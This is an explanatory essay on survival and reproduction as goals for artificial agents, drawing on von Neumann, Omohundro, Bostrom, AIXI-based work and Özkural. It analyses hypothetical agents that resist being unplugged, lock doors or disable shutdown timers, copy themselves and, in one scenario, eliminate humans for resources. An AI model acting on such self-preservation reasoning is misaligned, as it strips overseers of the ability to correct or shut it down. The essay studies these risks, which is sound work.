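# Survival and reproduction as open-ended goals for artificial agents

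## What does it mean for an artificial agent to have survival or reproduction as a goal?

An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that chooses actions it expects to serve a goal. People usually choose that goal, such as winning a game, answering a customer, or vacuuming a floor. An agent with survival as its goal would act to keep existing, and one with reproduction as its goal would act to produce more agents like itself. Writers have speculated about machines that reproduce since the 1860s, and in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in principle how one could be built. AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, now also covers the subject because neither goal has an obvious point at which an agent would have done enough.

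### Agents, rewards and goals

The definition of an agent leaves its machinery open. For the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all qualify, so long as the system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Economists express what an agent prefers as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that cannot be sure what its actions will lead to multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the largest sum:

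$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* an outcome and *U* the utility function.

Suppose a cleaning robot's utility function assigns 1 to a clean room by evening and 0 to anything else. The room is half clean and the battery is low. The robot estimates a 20 per cent chance of finishing on its remaining charge and a 95 per cent chance if it recharges at its dock first. The expected utilities are 0.2 and 0.95, so it docks, even though its utility function doesn't include electricity. The clean room is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and charging is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Once the room is clean, docking no longer increases expected utility, so the robot has no reason to do it.

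A reward is different again. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the training procedure returns a number, the reward, after the agent acts and makes actions that earned high numbers more likely in future. The agent may come to pursue something other than what the designer meant to reward. If the designer rewards the robot whenever its sensor picks up dust, the robot may learn to pursue a clean floor, or it may learn to pursue frequent dust readings, which it could also get by tipping out its own dust bag. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess program that keeps a running count of its wins. The program can raise the count without playing, which helps if its utility function refers to the count but not if the function refers to games won in the world. Similarly, an agent that was rewarded for staying switched on does not necessarily have staying on as a final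 goal, and an agent may have reasons to stay on without ever having been rewarded for it.

### Goals with an end and goals without one

Now the owner tells the robot to ignore the floor and keep its battery between 40 and 80 per cent. This is a simple case of homeostasis, which in animals means keeping internal variables such as temperature within a survivable range. The charge level has become a final goal, but one with an upper limit. At 60 per cent, more electricity would be no improvement, and charging above 80 would be a failure.

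However, the instruction has no time limit, so its effect depends heavily on how the robot interprets it. If the rule applies only while the robot is on, switching the robot off doesn't violate it. If the robot instead tries to maximise the total time its charge is in range, every further minute of operation adds to that total, and an instruction to regulate its charge becomes a goal to keep running.

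The owner's third instruction, to keep running for as long as possible, makes this explicit. Utility is now the number of hours the robot runs. No number of hours completes the task, and a spare battery or a second dock could always add a few more.

A bounded goal has a limit in time, scope or amount, so an agent can finish or satisfy it. An open-ended goal has no point of completion, no deadline and no cap on the resources that would be useful. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines one artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. The first goal is bounded because the number of grains is finite, while the second is open-ended because the digits of pi never end. Bostrom uses the examples to make a different point, that neither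 mind need value food, safety or its own existence as ends in themselves, since almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence.

Here, "open-ended" describes goals, but the term has a second technical meaning that describes a system's output. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended for a given observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Output is novel if there is always later output that is harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the past output improves the observer's predictions. One of the paper's examples is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which kept producing strategies during training that surprised human experts and that those experts could learn from. But winning a game of Go is a bounded goal, because each game ends. Conversely, the robot that tries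 to run forever has an open-ended goal, but its output might not be open-ended, since it might just sit on its dock.

### What survives

An animal has one body and one life, so there is little doubt about what its survival would mean. For a software agent, survival could mean the persistence of any of several things. Switching a cleaning robot off for the night ends the running process but leaves the stored model, the file that holds its program and whatever it has learned, intact on disk. Installing better cleaning software removes the old model, but the goal of a clean room carries on in the new one. Retraining the robot to guard the front door gives the same machine a different goal. If the robot's program has already spread to ten other robots, a line of copies will survive even if the first robot is destroyed.

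"Self-preservation" therefore covers quite different behaviour depending on which of these an agent protects. A robot that protected its running process would resist the nightly power cut. One that protected its stored model could accept the power cut but would resist deletion. One that protected its goals could also accept deletion if a successor took over the cleaning, but would resist retraining. A robot that protected its line of copies might sacrifice itself to save the other ten.

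Bostrom argues that for many software agents the goals would matter most. He suggests that humans tend to think of survival as more basic than keeping their aims because survival is usually one of their final goals. An agent that can move to another machine or copy itself exactly may have little use for any particular body or process, and it may make more sense to distinguish such agents by their goals than by their hardware or memories. The argument applies to agents that value survival only as a means. If the owner's third instruction had named a particular process on a particular machine, a duplicate would not satisfy it.

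### Copying, reproduction and self-improvement

If the robot can load its own program onto a second robot without human help, it can self-replicate. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the idea, uses "standard-replicators" for machines that make faithful copies of themselves and "evo-replicators" for those that can also evolve, because their copies vary and pass on the variations.

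A small copying error is enough to get from one to the other. Suppose the original robot heads for its dock when its charge falls to 20 per cent, and an error changes that number to 25 in one of the new robots. That robot passes 25 on to its own copies, so there is now reproduction with variation. If robots with the higher number get stranded less often, and so last longer and make more copies, the higher number will spread. This spread is selection, and it happens without any robot comparing the two numbers.

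An agent can improve itself without building a second robot, by changing its own program, training or hardware to become more capable. For instance, it might rewrite the routine that plans its route around the furniture. Omohundro points out that such a change benefits everything the agent does afterwards. For the same reason, a mistake that altered the agent's goal would spoil everything it did afterwards, judged by its current goal. The categories can overlap. A robot that builds a better robot with the same goal has improved something and reproduced something, and whether it has also survived depends on which of the candidates above one has in mind.

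None of this requires wanting. The biologist Richard Dawkins, as Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report, defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and ranked replicators by how many copies they yield, how accurate the copies are and how long they last. A gene qualifies, and so does a page in a photocopier. (Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection needs replicators at all; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* discusses the challenges.)

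An even simpler case is the set of evolution experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli began running on a computer at Princeton in 1953. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, describes the rule he had first tried by hand on graph paper. The world is a strip of squares, some of which hold whole numbers. At each step, a 3 copies itself to the square three places away, and a –3 copies itself three places in the opposite direction. When two numbers land on the same square, a different number appears there, which supplies the mutations. The numbers multiply, vary and crowd each other out, although the system contains no goal.

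Evolved animals have goals, but reproduction need not be one of them. Selection favored traits that left descendants, and many of those traits are motives with more immediate aims. Bostrom lists concerns we would expect an evolved creature to have, including food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators and the protection of offspring, as well as reproduction itself. A bird can feed its chicks without any idea of how many descendants it will leave. People who use contraception pursue sex while avoiding reproduction, which would make no sense if their final goal were to have as many descendants as possible. So we can't infer an agent's goals just from the fact that selection shaped it.

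### Four sources of survival-seeking behaviour

A robot on its way back to the dock might be going there for any of four reasons.

- **A designer gave it the goal.** The instruction to keep running for as long as possible does this directly.
- **Another goal makes survival useful.** The robot with half a floor left to clean is the example.
- **Selection favoured it.** An owner buys a hundred robots with slightly different programs, scraps those that stall and copies the rest. After enough rounds the surviving programs will be good at reaching the dock, even if the owner never gave charging a thought.
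- **It imitates people.** Suppose a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on huge amounts of human writing, controls the robot. That writing is full of characters, some of them robots, who plead for their lives. The model may produce the plea, or the action that goes with it, when someone reaches for the switch.

Three of these roughly match the ways Bostrom suggests one might predict the behaviour of a very intelligent artificial agent: from the goal its designers succeeded in giving it, from instrumental reasons that many goals share, and from motives it inherited from a human template. The template is a particular human brain that a computer would emulate in detail, and Bostrom warns that even this process could corrupt the motives. A language model inherits from humans much more loosely, through their writing, so a convincing written plea for life is weak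 evidence that the model has survival as a goal.

The trip to the dock looks the same in all four cases, so it would be more informative to watch what the robot does once the floor is clean, or once the owner announces that another machine will take over tomorrow. The robot that charges only to finish the room then has nothing left to protect, while the robot with the third instruction still does. The sources can also combine, as when the owner in the third case keeps whichever robots last longest, and those robots last because they were charging in order to clean.

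### From von Neumann to Omohundro

*Self-Reproducing Machines* recounts that, within ten years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), several writers were discussing machines that might reproduce and evolve. Von Neumann worked out a design for such machines in the late 1940s. He wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as a way of getting them. He was puzzled that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only build simpler machines, while living things have descended from ancestors far simpler than themselves. He required that the copies be able to inherit mutations, because copying alone, which a growing crystal also does, did not interest him.

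His machine has three units and a tape. The builder constructs any machine whose description it reads from a tape, the copier duplicates tapes, and the controller runs the other two. When the tape describes the machine itself, the controller has the copier duplicate the tape. The builder reads the description and assembles a new builder, copier and controller. The controller then gives the copied tape to the new machine, which can repeat the process.

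Von Neumann's builder follows the tape as a set of instructions, and his copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Using the tape in both ways also makes the machine evolvable. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* adds a fourth unit that has no part in the copying. If a mutation alters the description of this unit, the builder gives the offspring the altered unit and the copier gives it the altered tape, so later generations inherit the change too.

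When von Neumann died in 1957, he had worked out only one version of the design in detail, set on a grid of squares that change state step by step. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a single machine with its tape would take up about 200,000 squares, far more than any computer of the time could handle, and the first implementation, with some simplifications, dates from 1995. The machine can reproduce but not maintain itself, because the design included no energy supply or means of repair. It also has no goals in the sense used here, because it follows a fixed cycle without comparing outcomes. Artificial-life researchers later let populations of self-copying programs compete inside computers, mostly with the same limitations.

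Omohundro started with an agent that has a goal and asked what it would do to achieve it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. They would model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, protect those functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), applies the same reasoning to copying: if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and copies of itself would mean more chess, then it should try to make copies. Omohundro used the word "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom prefers the term "instrumental goals" because "drive" suggests an inner urge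 like those people feel and sometimes resist. He gives the example of filling in a tax return, which we would not normally say a person has a drive to do.

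## What would an agent do if survival and reproduction were its final goals?

The owner's third instruction to the cleaning robot, to keep running for as long as possible, makes survival a final goal. How far the robot would go to obey depends largely on how much weight it gives to the distant future.

### Lifetimes and time horizons

Suppose the robot faces the same chance of destruction, *h*, every year. This assumes that it doesn't age, which is reasonable for a machine with a supply of spare parts. *Synthesizing Methuselah* (Gibson, 2023) suggests that an artificial general intelligence, a machine about as broadly capable as a person, could in theory be ageless if it had enough resources. With a constant risk, the robot's expected lifetime is 1/*h* years, so a risk of 1 per cent a year gives 100 years. If the robot moves its dock away from the stairs and so cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent,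 its expected lifetime rises to 200 years. The next halving adds 200 years and the one after that adds 400, so each halving adds more than the last.

Designers often make an agent discount the future. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, next year counts for 0.9 of this year, the year after for 0.81, and so on. The value of staying on becomes

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl(0.9(1-h)\bigr)^t = \frac{1}{1-0.9(1-h)}$$

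The table compares the two robots with a third, whose goal covers only the next ten years.

| Yearly chance of destruction | Expected lifetime in years | Value with discounting | Expected years within a ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9.17 | 9.56 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 9.57 | 9.78 |
| 0.25% | 400 | 9.78 | 9.89 |
| 0 | no limit | 10 | 10 |

The lifetime maximiser would give up almost 100 years of running to get the first halving. The discounting robot would give up less than five months of running now for the same halving, and only about ten months for perfect safety, so it would not spend a decade building a bunker.

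An agent that discounts the future still has reason to protect itself. Every reduction in risk raises the total slightly, so the discounting robot would accept any protection that had no downside. If someone is about to destroy it tonight, it stands to lose the whole 9.17, so it has good reason to resist.

The ten-year limit also works only if it is part of the robot's goal. If the owner installs a timer that permanently cuts the power after ten years, but the robot values every year it runs, the timer is another hazard and the robot has a reason to disable it.

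### Why more resources always help

If the robot faces the same risk of destruction every year, it is certain to be destroyed eventually. Even at 0.5 per cent a year, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To do much better, it has to keep lowering the risk, which requires spare parts, a second site, or savings to pay for repairs.

Insurance companies face a similar problem, and Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, borrow their mathematics. A company starts with capital *u* and receives premiums at a steady rate *c*. Claims arrive at random, on average μ per unit of time, with an average size of 1/λ. If premiums exceed average claims, the probability that the company ever goes bankrupt is

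$$\psi(u) = \frac{\mu}{c\lambda}\, e^{(\mu/c-\lambda)u}$$

In their example, an insurance company collects premiums at a rate of 0.2 and pays claims at an average rate of 0.1. With a starting capital of 1, it has a 4 per cent chance of ruin and otherwise stays in business forever. More starting capital always lowers the chance of ruin, though never to zero. By the same formula, the chance is about 0.3 per cent with a capital of 2 and about 0.03 per cent with a capital of 3.

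Unlike the robot with a fixed risk, the company can last forever, because its reserves tend to grow and its risk shrinks as they do. A robot that halved its yearly risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, would have a 98 per cent chance of never being destroyed. This is why a lifetime maximiser can always use more resources.

Zimmermann and colleagues score an action by the probability that the agent avoids ruin forever, which they call "liveness", so that they don't have to pick an arbitrary planning horizon. They present this as a complement to ordinary goals and show that an agent pursuing it need not be cautious. In one simulation, an insurer that held its capital in cash went bankrupt in month 273, while one that faced the same claims but invested in German shares was still in business when the simulation ended after 302 months. Average claims were twice the premiums, so the cash could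 only run down. The simulation illustrates how an apparently safe choice can lead to ruin, though it was a single run over a period when shares did well.

### The survival agent

Formal work on survival mostly starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but theorists can reason about what it would do.

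Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place such an agent's program inside its environment, which can read the program and overwrite it. If *c*₀ is the original program and *c*ₜ the program at step *t*, their survival agent has the utility function

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent adds up this utility over a fixed number of future steps, counting each step equally. This window moves forward with the agent, so the agent never reaches the end of its task. But it ignores any danger just beyond the window, even one it should start preparing for now.

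This definition equates survival with the survival of the program. If the environment deletes the program and restores it a step later, the agent loses one step of utility and continues. If someone replaces it with a better program, the agent gets zero utility from then on, however well the new program performs.

Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments a survival agent will stop exploring, even though it can avoid only the dangers it knows about. In their example, the environment leaves the agent's program alone if the agent takes one action, but deletes the program for a step if it takes another. Once the agent assigns deletion a high enough probability, it never tries the second action again. If that action later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent won't find out. A robot whose program once crashed on a wet kitchen floor might likewise stay out of the kitchen for good.

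They also argue that a reward-seeking agent can end up behaving exactly like the survival agent. Suppose it has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations, including the reward signal. It sets the reward permanently to the maximum, after which only a change to its program can lower the reward. The equivalence holds for an agent that knows its environment completely and whose only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. A knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive, but survival isn't enough for it, because it has to keep encountering things it did not predict. For both the reward-seeking and the knowledge-seeking agent, survival is only a means to another goal.

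A utility maximiser and a survival agent would act differently if offered a reward for giving up their program. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, call one such offer the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can have an extremely high reward, but only if it changes itself so that it can take no further actions apart from some default. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility maximiser would accept, because no other action would give it as much reward. The survival agent would refuse, because its utility function includes no reward that could make up for losing its program.

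Ring and Orseau call most of their claims "arguments" rather than theorems. Their model also leaves out an obvious way to die, because the agent's program runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment, and nothing in the environment can break that device. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) later removed this protection by having the environment carry out the agent's computations.

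### Death in universal AI

AIXI has no explicit idea of death, but its mathematics leaves room for one. Before each observation, the agent gives every possible observation a probability, and in AIXI's model these probabilities can add up to less than one. Suppose the robot gives a 60 per cent chance to seeing a clean floor next and a 37 per cent chance to seeing a dirty one, and there is nothing else it could see. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 3 per cent as the robot's estimate of the chance that it will die before it sees anything. For a history *x*, an action *a* and possible next observations *e*, the probability of death is

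$$L(x,a) = 1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid x,a)$$

where ν is the model of the environment. They compare this with a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same observation and the same reward forever. If that reward is zero, they prove, every policy has the same value under both definitions. An agent that uses AIXI's kind of model therefore behaves as if death were worth exactly zero, although nobody wrote that number down.

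Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change whether the robot prefers to live or die. Suppose the robot earns 0.7 for each ordinary day and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 a day. Staying on is worth 7 and death is worth 0, so it stays on. Now the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from –1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. An ordinary day now earns –0.3, so staying on is worth –3. Death is still worth 0, so the robot prefers to die.

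Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will not take an action certain to kill it immediately if rewards are never negative and some available action is worth more than zero. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available. In standard reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's behavior. The same would be true here if the designer included the death state in the model and shifted its reward too. Death would then earn –1 a day, or –10 in total, so the robot would prefer to stay on for a total of –3.

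The theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate. An agent with positive rewards will accept a smaller risk of death for a large enough reward. It will aim purely to maximise its lifetime only if every step alive earns the same reward and it doesn't discount future rewards.

The theory also implies that the longer an agent survives, the safer it will believe it is. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that its house exposes it to a 1 per cent daily risk of destruction or to none. After 300 uneventful days, it should put the chance that the house is dangerous below 5 per cent. Only its own destruction could have been evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, falls towards zero even if the true risk stays the same.

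This applies only to dangers the agent has faced. If one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it may go on believing that the jump would kill it. Together with the tendency to stop exploring, this suggests that the agent would grow overconfident about risks it has survived and stay permanently wary of things it has never tried.

Reading the missing probability as death is a choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, calls this reading an interpretation. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ones they study, but I expect the point about reward scales to apply to any agent whose designer doesn't explicitly set the value of death.

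### Two pictures of a survivalist AI

None of these models contains other agents. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) asks how a very powerful AI would treat its neighbours if its only aim were to extend its expected lifespan, and gives two answers that are hard to reconcile.

In his first description, the "survivalist AI" does whatever physical immortality requires, perhaps using up whole galaxies, and then only maintains itself. Nobody can trust it or cooperate with it, because every other intelligent being is a potential threat to it. Once it judges that others are using too many of the resources it needs, it disposes of them, beginning with humans. In his second description, the AI is close to an ideal form of artificial life, with the same basic goal as every living thing. If it gives up its obsession with "true" immortality and has plenty of energy from a star, it will probably be peaceful.

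The risk an AI would accept to eliminate its neighbours depends on how it values future years. Suppose that it faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, of which 0.2 percentage points come from its neighbours. Eliminating them would raise its expected lifetime from 100 to 125 years. If it maximises its expected lifetime, it gains from attacking whenever its chance of dying in the attempt is below 20 per cent. If it values each year of survival at 0.9 times the year before, that chance must be below 2 per cent.

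So the outcome depends partly on the time horizon, which is why the condition about "true" immortality matters. An AI that gives up on immortality no longer has quite the same goal. Abundant energy removes a reason to fight over resources, but it doesn't remove the 0.2 points of risk that come from the neighbours.

The neighbours might also be useful. If they supply the AI's electricity and repairs, and its yearly risk without them would be 3 per cent, killing them would cut its expected lifetime to 33 years. The violent picture therefore depends on three assumptions: the AI no longer needs anyone, it is strong enough to win with little loss, and its neighbours remain dangerous whatever agreements they make. For the peaceful picture to hold, at least one of these must be false, or a safe enough life must be able to satisfy the AI's goal.

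Özkural offers no model of either AI, and he considers it very unlikely that a misprogrammed AI would destroy humanity. Even so, he ranks survival as the third riskiest of eleven possible goals, after the pursuit of control and of capital. He suggests that a selfless version, which sought the greatest survival of everyone, would try to bring peace.

### Staying an individual and outgrowing oneself

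Some writers think persistence alone is too narrow a goal for an intelligent system. Weaver's doctoral thesis, *Open Ended Intelligence*, pairs it with change. The thesis describes two aims: individuation, which means remaining a distinct individual under uncertain conditions and with limited resources, and self-transcendence, which means growing into something radically different that the earlier self could not have understood. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel builds on this in *Open-Ended Motivations*. He combines the two aims into one goal and adds a second goal of enabling every other system to pursue them.

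The aims support each other up to a point, because a system may need to be strong and complex before it can transform itself. They also conflict, because a radical transformation can end the individual that began it. Goertzel addresses this conflict with paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false without implying every other statement. He argues that "future me is the same as past me" is such a statement for a system that is really growing. An expected-utility maximiser would instead trade one aim off against the other using a single number.

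The survival agent could never accept this goal, since it counts any change to its program as a loss. Goertzel's agent would be much more flexible but harder to predict. Goertzel says that one generally can't foresee which goals the agent will appear to pursue after it transcends itself.

He also claims that such an intelligence would never act like the paperclip maximiser, a standard example of a powerful AI with a trivial goal, because covering the universe with paperclips would destroy its own individuality. This follows from his definition of open-ended intelligence. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser might be possible, but says it would be better classed with atom bombs than with minds. He does not say how an agent should choose when two systems need the same resources to keep existing, though an agent with the goal of helping all systems would most need guidance in that case.

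### What a reproducing agent would do

An agent whose final goal is reproduction has less reason to protect itself, because it can sacrifice itself if that leaves more copies. If ten copies of a program double in number every three days, there will be 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, copies after thirty days.

Each copy needs a computer to run on, so growth can't continue at that rate. The logistic equation is a simple way to include a limit:

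$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, *K* is the largest number that the available resources can support, and *r* is the growth rate when resources are plentiful. For a three-day doubling time, *r* is about 0.231 a day. The table assumes that *K* is 10,000.

| Day | Copies without a limit | Copies with room for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 320 | 310 |
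| 30 | 10,240 | 5,062 |
| 45 | 327,680 | 9,704 |
| 60 | 10,485,760 | 9,990 |

For the first two weeks the limit makes almost no difference, so someone watching only the number of copies would have little warning of it. Finding more room doesn't postpone the limit for long. The population reaches half its maximum on day 30 if there is room for 10,000 copies, and on day 33 if there is room for 20,000.

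At the limit, the agent's behaviour depends on how its goal counts copies. If it counts copies that exist at the same time, the agent has a reason to find more computers, or to make its copies smaller so that more fit. Özkural notices a similar problem with the goal of maximising the number of free minds, which an AI could meet by filling the universe with small, identical ones. If the goal counts every copy ever made, the agent could raise the count by deleting a copy and making it again. Either way, the designer would have to say what qualifies as a copy and how capable it has to be.

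### When a copy counts, and when it competes

An agent that counts a copy's survival as its own can protect itself using few resources by making copies. Two copies might run in different buildings, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year. If a surviving copy can replace a lost one by the end of the year, the chance of losing both in any year is 0.01 per cent, so the pair would last 10,000 years on average.

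Extra copies don't protect an agent against a danger that they all share. If each year brings a 0.1 per cent chance that every copy will be destroyed at once, for example by a flaw in their common program, no number of copies can raise the expected lifetime above 1,000 years. The agent would then do better to spread its copies across different kinds of hardware or, if its goal allows it, to make them differ from one another.

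If an agent's goal is the survival of one particular running process, a copy of that agent may be a rival from the start. For example, two identical robots might share a house with one charging dock, each with the goal of keeping itself running. They have the same program, but "itself" refers to a different robot in each, so each gains by keeping the other off the dock. If their goal were instead to keep at least one robot with this program running, they would not have this conflict and could take turns or leave the dock to whichever was in better repair.

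Whether copies compete also depends on resources. While many computers are unused, even copies with self-centred goals can mostly ignore each other. Once nearly all are in use, one copy can grow only if another gives something up. Goertzel calls a group of agents cooperative if each aims for an outcome that can't be improved for any member, or for the group as a whole, without making another member worse off. Limited resources and members' inability to see into one another are among the obstacles he lists. Copies that began with a shared goal could also become rivals if errors changed what they counted as their own kind, and selection could then favour the more competitive ones, as a later section explains.

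### Improved successors

An agent that wants to survive or make many copies of itself can usually do better by becoming more capable. The survival agent is an exception, because its definition of survival rules out any change to its own program. An agent with a looser definition has to decide which successors count as its survival.

One approach is to require proof before any self-modification. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it can prove that the rewrite is useful according to its utility function. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that approve a change only if they can prove it safe, and find that the rules for reasoning about successors are hard to get right. Rules that are too strong become inconsistent and may let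 the agent approve obviously bad changes, while rules that are too weak prevent it from approving obviously good ones. Part of the difficulty is that a successor usually reasons at least as powerfully as the original, and a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates what the modification will do and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. The next section considers why such an agent would usually try to keep its goals.

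An agent that meets the second condition may still take large risks if it can't be sure of the first. Suppose an upgrade would halve the agent's yearly risk of destruction from 1 to 0.5 per cent, but might also change its goal, and the present agent places no value on a successor with a different goal. For a lifetime maximiser, the upgrade is worthwhile if the chance of a changed goal is below 50 per cent, because the upgrade doubles the expected lifetime. For an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the chance has to be below about 4 per cent.

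Now suppose that upgrades keep becoming available, and that each one halves the remaining risk of destruction but has a 10 per cent chance of changing the agent's goal. The discounting agent turns down the first one. The lifetime maximiser accepts them all, because each upgrade multiplies its expected lifetime by 1.8. After ten upgrades, there is a 65 per cent chance that the resulting machine no longer has survival as its goal.

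## Would agents given other goals also act to preserve themselves?

Most designers will ask an agent to do a task such as cleaning a floor, winning at chess or managing a company's accounts, rather than to survive or reproduce. Such an agent may still protect itself if that helps with the task. The best-known argument that most capable agents would protect themselves is about a robot that plays chess.

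### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro considers a robot whose utility function counts only games of chess. He predicts that, unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reaches this prediction by arguing for one drive at a time.

A faster algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has a reason to rewrite its own code. Its designers might block its access to the code, or make it averse to changing the code. Omohundro expects a capable robot to look for ways around either measure. For instance, it could write a second program to run the faster algorithm and leave its own code unchanged.

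If the robot expects its later versions to rewrite themselves too, it also has a reason to state its goal explicitly, so that those versions keep pursuing that goal.

A self-improving machine should also make its preferences consistent. Omohundro's example is someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Competitors in a market and competing species exploit such inconsistencies, but only the ones they happen to find. A self-improving machine could search its own program for all of them. Bostrom is less sure that it would, because an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs.

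The remaining drives follow more directly from the goal. If the designers changed the utility function so that the robot also played checkers, it would play less chess, a worse outcome under its present utility function. If someone unplugged it, it would play no chess at all. Space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so getting more of them, even by taking them from others, would let the robot play more or better chess.

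Self-protection doesn't depend on the earlier steps. A chess-playing robot that couldn't rewrite its code and had inconsistent preferences about cities would still be unable to play if someone unplugged it.

### When staying on is useful

Bostrom calls his version of the claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He is more cautious than Omohundro, and claims only that agents would care about their survival to some degree and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

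A formula helps to show what those conditions are. Suppose an action would raise the agent's chance of staying on by Δ*s*. Let *p*ₒₙ be its chance of achieving the goal if it stays on, *p*ₒff the chance if it doesn't, and *c* the amount by which the action itself lowers the chance of success, for example by wasting time. The agent gains from the action if

$$\Delta s\,(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}) > c$$

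Suppose the cleaning robot's owner often switches it off at lunchtime. If the robot stays on, it has a 95 per cent chance of cleaning the floor by evening. If it is switched off, nobody will clean the floor. Locking the door would raise the robot's chance of staying on from 50 to 90 per cent, but the delay would lower its chance of finishing by 3 percentage points. The increased chance of staying on adds 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38, to the probability that the floor gets cleaned, far more than the 0.03 lost to the delay.

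Now suppose a second robot would take over if the first were switched off, with a 90 per cent chance of finishing. Locking the door is then worth only 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02, so the first robot should clean the floor instead. If the second robot were the better cleaner, the first would do best to let the owner switch it off.

The argument therefore applies only to an agent whose goal concerns the future, because otherwise *p*ₒₙ and *p*ₒff are equal. The agent must also have an available action that affects its survival, because otherwise Δ*s* is zero. Finally, it must have enough foresight to estimate these quantities. Bostrom mostly discusses superintelligent agents because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

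Ordinary chess programs don't meet these conditions. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that such a program searches over chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. However much computing power it had, its search would never include the possibility of being unplugged. This is a good objection to treating existing chess programs as early versions of Omohundro's robot. It is weaker against a system that can send messages, run code and change files on the computer it runs on, because that system's plans can include actions that affect whether it keeps running.

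An agent with certain goals might even do best by switching itself off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible.

### Survival without an instinct

The chess robot's behaviour can seem implausible because it resembles an animal's. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems have not gone through it. Intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, so it can serve whatever goal people set. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and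 female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies.

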